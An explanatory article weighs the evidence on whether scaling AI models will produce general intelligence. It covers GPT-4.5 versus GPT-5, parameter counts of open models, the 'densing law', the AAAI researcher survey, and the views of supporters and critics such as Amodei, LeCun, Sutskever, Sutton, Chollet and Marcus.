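Comparing models released together removes some of the differences other than size. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6.2 Sol 57 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 5 points higher at four times the price per token. If Astra is the larger model, as its price suggests, its higher score is some evidence that size still helps when the methods are similar. It is only suggestive, because the two might also differ in how long they were trained.

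### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI tested a simple form of scaling with GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025 and described as its largest model so far. GPT-4.5 did not write out long reasoning before answering. GPT-5 followed in August and was much better at mathematics and programming, yet Epoch estimated that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5.

Epoch's explanation is that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers was producing large gains for comparatively little compute. OpenAI could get a strong product sooner by applying it to a smaller model than to one the size of GPT-4.5. GPT-5 could also reason at length before it answered, which shifted some of the computation from training to use.

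GPT-5 apparently performed better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute, so more training compute cannot be the reason it was better. Epoch's compute figures are estimates, since OpenAI published neither model's training compute. The case is evidence against judging a system's capability by model size alone, but it doesn't show that larger networks had stopped helping. A model as large as GPT-4.5 with GPT-5's training might have been better than either, at a greater cost. Epoch expected later models to return to larger training runs.

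### Models whose weights anyone can count

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can count them. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.05 trillion weights, of which it uses 49 billion for each token. GPT-3 had about 174 billion weights and used all of them for every token.

Mistral Large 4 has six times as many weights as GPT-3 but uses less than a third as many for each token. It is also far more capable. The comparison can therefore support either the view that size is decisive or the view that design matters more, depending on which count is used. The total limits how much a model can store, while the number used per token limits how much computation it does in one pass, so the two counts may matter for different tasks.

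Comparing many open models over time gives a better idea of how much the other causes contribute. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University did this by measuring what they call capability density:

density = effective weights / actual weights

To find a model's effective number of weights, researchers first trained a series of reference models of different sizes and fitted curves relating size to performance. They then tested another model and calculated how many weights a reference model would need to perform equally well. If a model with 4 billion weights performs as well as a reference model with 8 billion, its density is 2.

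Among open models, the highest density doubled about every three and a half months, a trend the researchers named the densing law. At that rate, density rises about elevenfold in a year, so performance that requires 100 billion weights today would require about 9 billion a year from now. Better data, better training methods and changes in design could all contribute.

The trend may overstate real progress. Developers know the popular tests and can train their models on similar questions, which would raise a model's measured density without making it more useful elsewhere. Many small models also learn from the answers of large ones, which had to be built first, so the small models' density partly reflects the larger models' abilities.

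The densing law is also weaker evidence against the scaling claim than it first appears. Effective weights can be calculated only because larger reference models perform better than smaller ones, and the calculation compares models at levels of performance that some model has already reached. A laboratory trying to surpass the best existing system could use the improved methods in a larger network and benefit from both. If density rose elevenfold while the number of weights doubled, the effective size would rise twenty-two-fold, and nearly all of that increase would come from the higher density.

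## What researchers judge about scaling

Outsiders can't tell how much of a commercial model's ability comes from its size, so public debate often relies on specialists' opinions. One widely quoted figure comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in which about three-quarters of respondents doubted that scaling would lead to general intelligence.

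### The AAAI survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of respondents to an AAAI (2025) survey considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The survey received 475 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. AAAI ran the survey for a report on the future of AI research, which a panel of 24 experienced researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025.

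The 76% probably comes from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% those on robots and other embodied systems, and 36% those for *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter on exaggerated claims. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, that would be about 150 to 260 people. With a random sample of 150, the margin of error would still be only about 7 percentage points. Self-selection is a greater problem, because people with strong doubts about AGI may have been more willing to answer.

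### What counts as a current approach

Some respondents may have taken "scaling up current AI approaches" to mean training larger language models on more text. Others may have included reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, which laboratories were already using by early 2025. GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.5, for example, is evidence against scaling in the narrow sense but in favour of it in the broad sense.

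News reports changed the question further. TechSpot described it as a question about adding computing power and data to current models, and The Decoder presented the result as scepticism about language models. The original question covers every current approach, including ones that don't involve language.

In the same survey, 61.8% of respondents to the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they use explicit rules and logic. This helps explain the scepticism, because anyone who believes it will expect a neural network to fall short at any size. Language models have since found proofs of research-level theorems, though Lean, a symbolic system, often checks the proofs.

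O'Donovan and colleagues published a larger survey a year after the AAAI's, but it doesn't show whether opinion has changed. They collected their 4,260 responses in the summer of 2024, and they asked whether AGI is inevitable, not whether scaling will produce it. Fifty-one percent agreed that it is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral. If the two surveys reached people with similar opinions, at least 27% of researchers both consider AGI inevitable and doubt that scaling current approaches will achieve it.

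### Arguments that scale is enough

Supporters of scaling often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the essay argues that general methods that use a lot of computation usually work better than attempts to recreate human thinking. Chess and Go were among Sutton's examples. This supports the design claim but only partly supports the scaling claim, because Sutton named both search and learning as methods that keep improving with more computation, and a program can search for longer without a larger network.

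The essayist Gwern Branwen came closer to the scaling claim in "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020), written after GPT-3's release. He argued that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train larger versions on more data. More sophisticated behaviour should then appear, because it is the easiest way for the network to predict so much varied material. In 2022, DeepMind researchers wrote that an agent that can do many tasks, and learn others with little extra data, "can be obtained by scaling data, compute and parameters". *Position* (2026) quotes this and replies that the scaling laws themselves predict smaller and smaller gains.

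Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is one of the most prominent supporters of scaling. In an interview quoted in *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), he guessed that a shortage of data would not stop progress, since there are many sources and many ways to generate more. By 2025 he was saying that AGI could arrive as early as 2026, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI systems" by late 2026 or early 2027.

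Other laboratories are less certain. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, but he saw about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas were still missing. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. Genewein and colleagues think scaling might be enough to go from AGI to superintelligence. Their central question is whether developers can keep scaling for long enough, because money, technology and natural resources would also have to grow by many orders of magnitude.

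### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in February 2025 that developers would not reach human-level AI just by making large language models bigger, Fortune reported. He thinks these models lack a world model, an internal representation that lets a mind predict the effects of its actions. He also thinks they cannot plan and have no sensory contact with the physical world.

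LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary instead of every word or pixel. This lets it ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. A robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, moved unfamiliar objects on command.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models form a world model when they learn to predict accurately. In 2022, researchers trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it the board or the rules. They found a representation of the board in its internal activity, and the network used it to choose moves. Other researchers trained transformers to predict driving directions in New York City. The models became almost perfect at this, but the map they implied contained impossible streets.

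LeCun's approach may also need scale. Oliver Cameron, who runs a company that builds world models, compares today's general-purpose ones with GPT-2, the small predecessor of GPT-3. They will need far more data to improve as much as language models did, and first-person video of everyday tasks is harder to collect than text.

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found the company Safe Superintelligence, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. He now thinks the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His main reason is that models generalise much worse than people, so they need far more examples to learn and fail more easily on unfamiliar cases.

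Learning to drive illustrates that difference. *Transformer*'s reporter needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence, or about 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has travelled more than 200 million miles, over 100,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation. But the comparison exaggerates how little experience human learning requires, because a teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move. Patel adds that people also inherit information that evolution built into the genome over hundreds of millions of years.

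Sutton himself now criticizes language models. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he objected that they learn to imitate what people say instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He thinks they depend so heavily on human knowledge that they may be another example of the mistake described in "The Bitter Lesson". David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero research and studied under Sutton, left DeepMind to build systems that learn entirely from experience. Both men still want to use enormous amounts of computation, but for learning from experience instead of imitating people.

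François Chollet doubts scaling because he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, a definition he has defended since 2019. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on his ARC puzzles in December 2024, he called it a genuine breakthrough. He credited the model's new way of reasoning and said that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have achieved the same result.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (2022) that networks which learn statistical patterns will keep making careless errors, and that developers should combine them with symbolic reasoning. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, founded a company to do this. He compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and weights but always has some holes. His company reports that its system designed a strong, flexible and light sheet with a structure like a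 butterfly's wing. But when *Transformer*'s reporter and editor gave the same task to Claude Opus 4.8, it produced something similar, so the example doesn't show that a symbolic component was necessary.

### Doubting scaling without doubting superintelligence

Most of these critics doubt that scaling will raise artificial systems above the human level, but they accept that such systems are possible. Sutskever's company exists to build superintelligence, and Silver expects it to emerge from systems that learn through experience. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer, but he has also said that machines will eventually surpass people in every field. Marcus objects to the present methods, not to the goal. The AAAI report finds "no intrinsic obstacles" to embodied agents with "human-level performance or beyond".

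Chollet is a partial exception, because his 2017 essay denied that improving a single mind could raise intelligence without limit. That claim is compatible with machines somewhat more intelligent than people. Deutsch goes further and holds that no mind could understand anything a human could not. His argument is unrelated to the debate about language models, so it would not be supported by evidence that scaling had stopped working, or necessarily refuted by further progress from scaling.

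### Earlier predictions and what followed

Researchers have both overestimated and underestimated neural networks over the decades. When the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s, *The New York Times* described it as the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious. By 1971, AI researchers had largely turned to hand-written rules. Every large language model now runs on a neural network descended from the perceptron.

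Patel's December 2023 essay records more recent expectations through a debate between two invented characters, a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic expected high-quality text to run out within a year and pointed out that Google's Gemini Ultra had used perhaps five times as much compute as GPT-4 without clearly surpassing it. The sceptic also said that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could improve a language model's underlying abilities. The believer replied that reinforcement learning would become practical once models succeeded at a hard task even once in a hundred tries, because training could then reward the successes.

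The believer's prediction has held up better. *Transformer* attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning, programming and computer use to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Progress also continued past Marcus's wall, but his complaint about reliability remains relevant because even GPT-6 Astra often gives wrong answers instead of answering "I don't know."

The sceptic also made a prediction in numbers. Extrapolating the scaling curves suggested that a model would need about 10³⁵ operations of training compute to write a convincing scientific paper. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year. Even at the higher rate, six years of growth from GPT-3 would bring it only to:

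3 × 10²³ × 6⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations

That is about one seven-millionth of the sceptic's estimate, yet OpenAI has published hundreds of mathematics manuscripts written by a model. Referees have not checked them all, but the estimate was evidently far too high. The sceptic assumed that models would have to improve mainly by getting better at predicting text, but developers found more efficient ways to improve the models' reasoning.

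The believer expected each new generation of GPT to use about a hundred times as much compute as the last, but GPT-5 did not follow that pattern. The progress since 2023 has required written reasoning, reinforcement learning and better software around the models, as well as larger training runs. Patel allowed for this in his own forecast, which gave a 70% chance of AGI by 2040 through a combination of scaling, better algorithms and better hardware.

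### How much weight expert opinion deserves

Nobody has a track record of correctly predicting AGI, because the question remains unresolved. Experts' forecasts also change quickly. The median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a survey a year later, according to a report by Sarma and colleagues that language models drafted under human direction. In the second survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Slow adoption by employers might explain part of this 69-year gap, but its size suggests that the wording of the question strongly affects the answers.

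Commercial interests may influence judgments about scaling. *Fortune* notes that predictions of imminent AGI help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computers and energy. Sarma and colleagues add that the companies investing most often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending isn't independent evidence that the forecasts are right. But many critics also have money at stake. LeCun's and Silver's new companies have each raised more than a billion dollars to pursue alternatives. University researchers usually can't afford to train the largest models, so they may have a professional reason to hope that new ideas matter more than size.

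Who responds to a survey also affects the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president and a member of its 2025 panel, declined to take part in an AI Impacts survey because he thought its questions promoted the idea that AI threatens human existence. If others who shared his view also declined, the results would overstate researchers' concern about that threat. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers and analysed responses from about 4% of them.

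Experts can disagree widely even on a precise question. The Millennium Prize Problems are mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward for each solution. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%. The AAAI's question was much less precise, since respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach.
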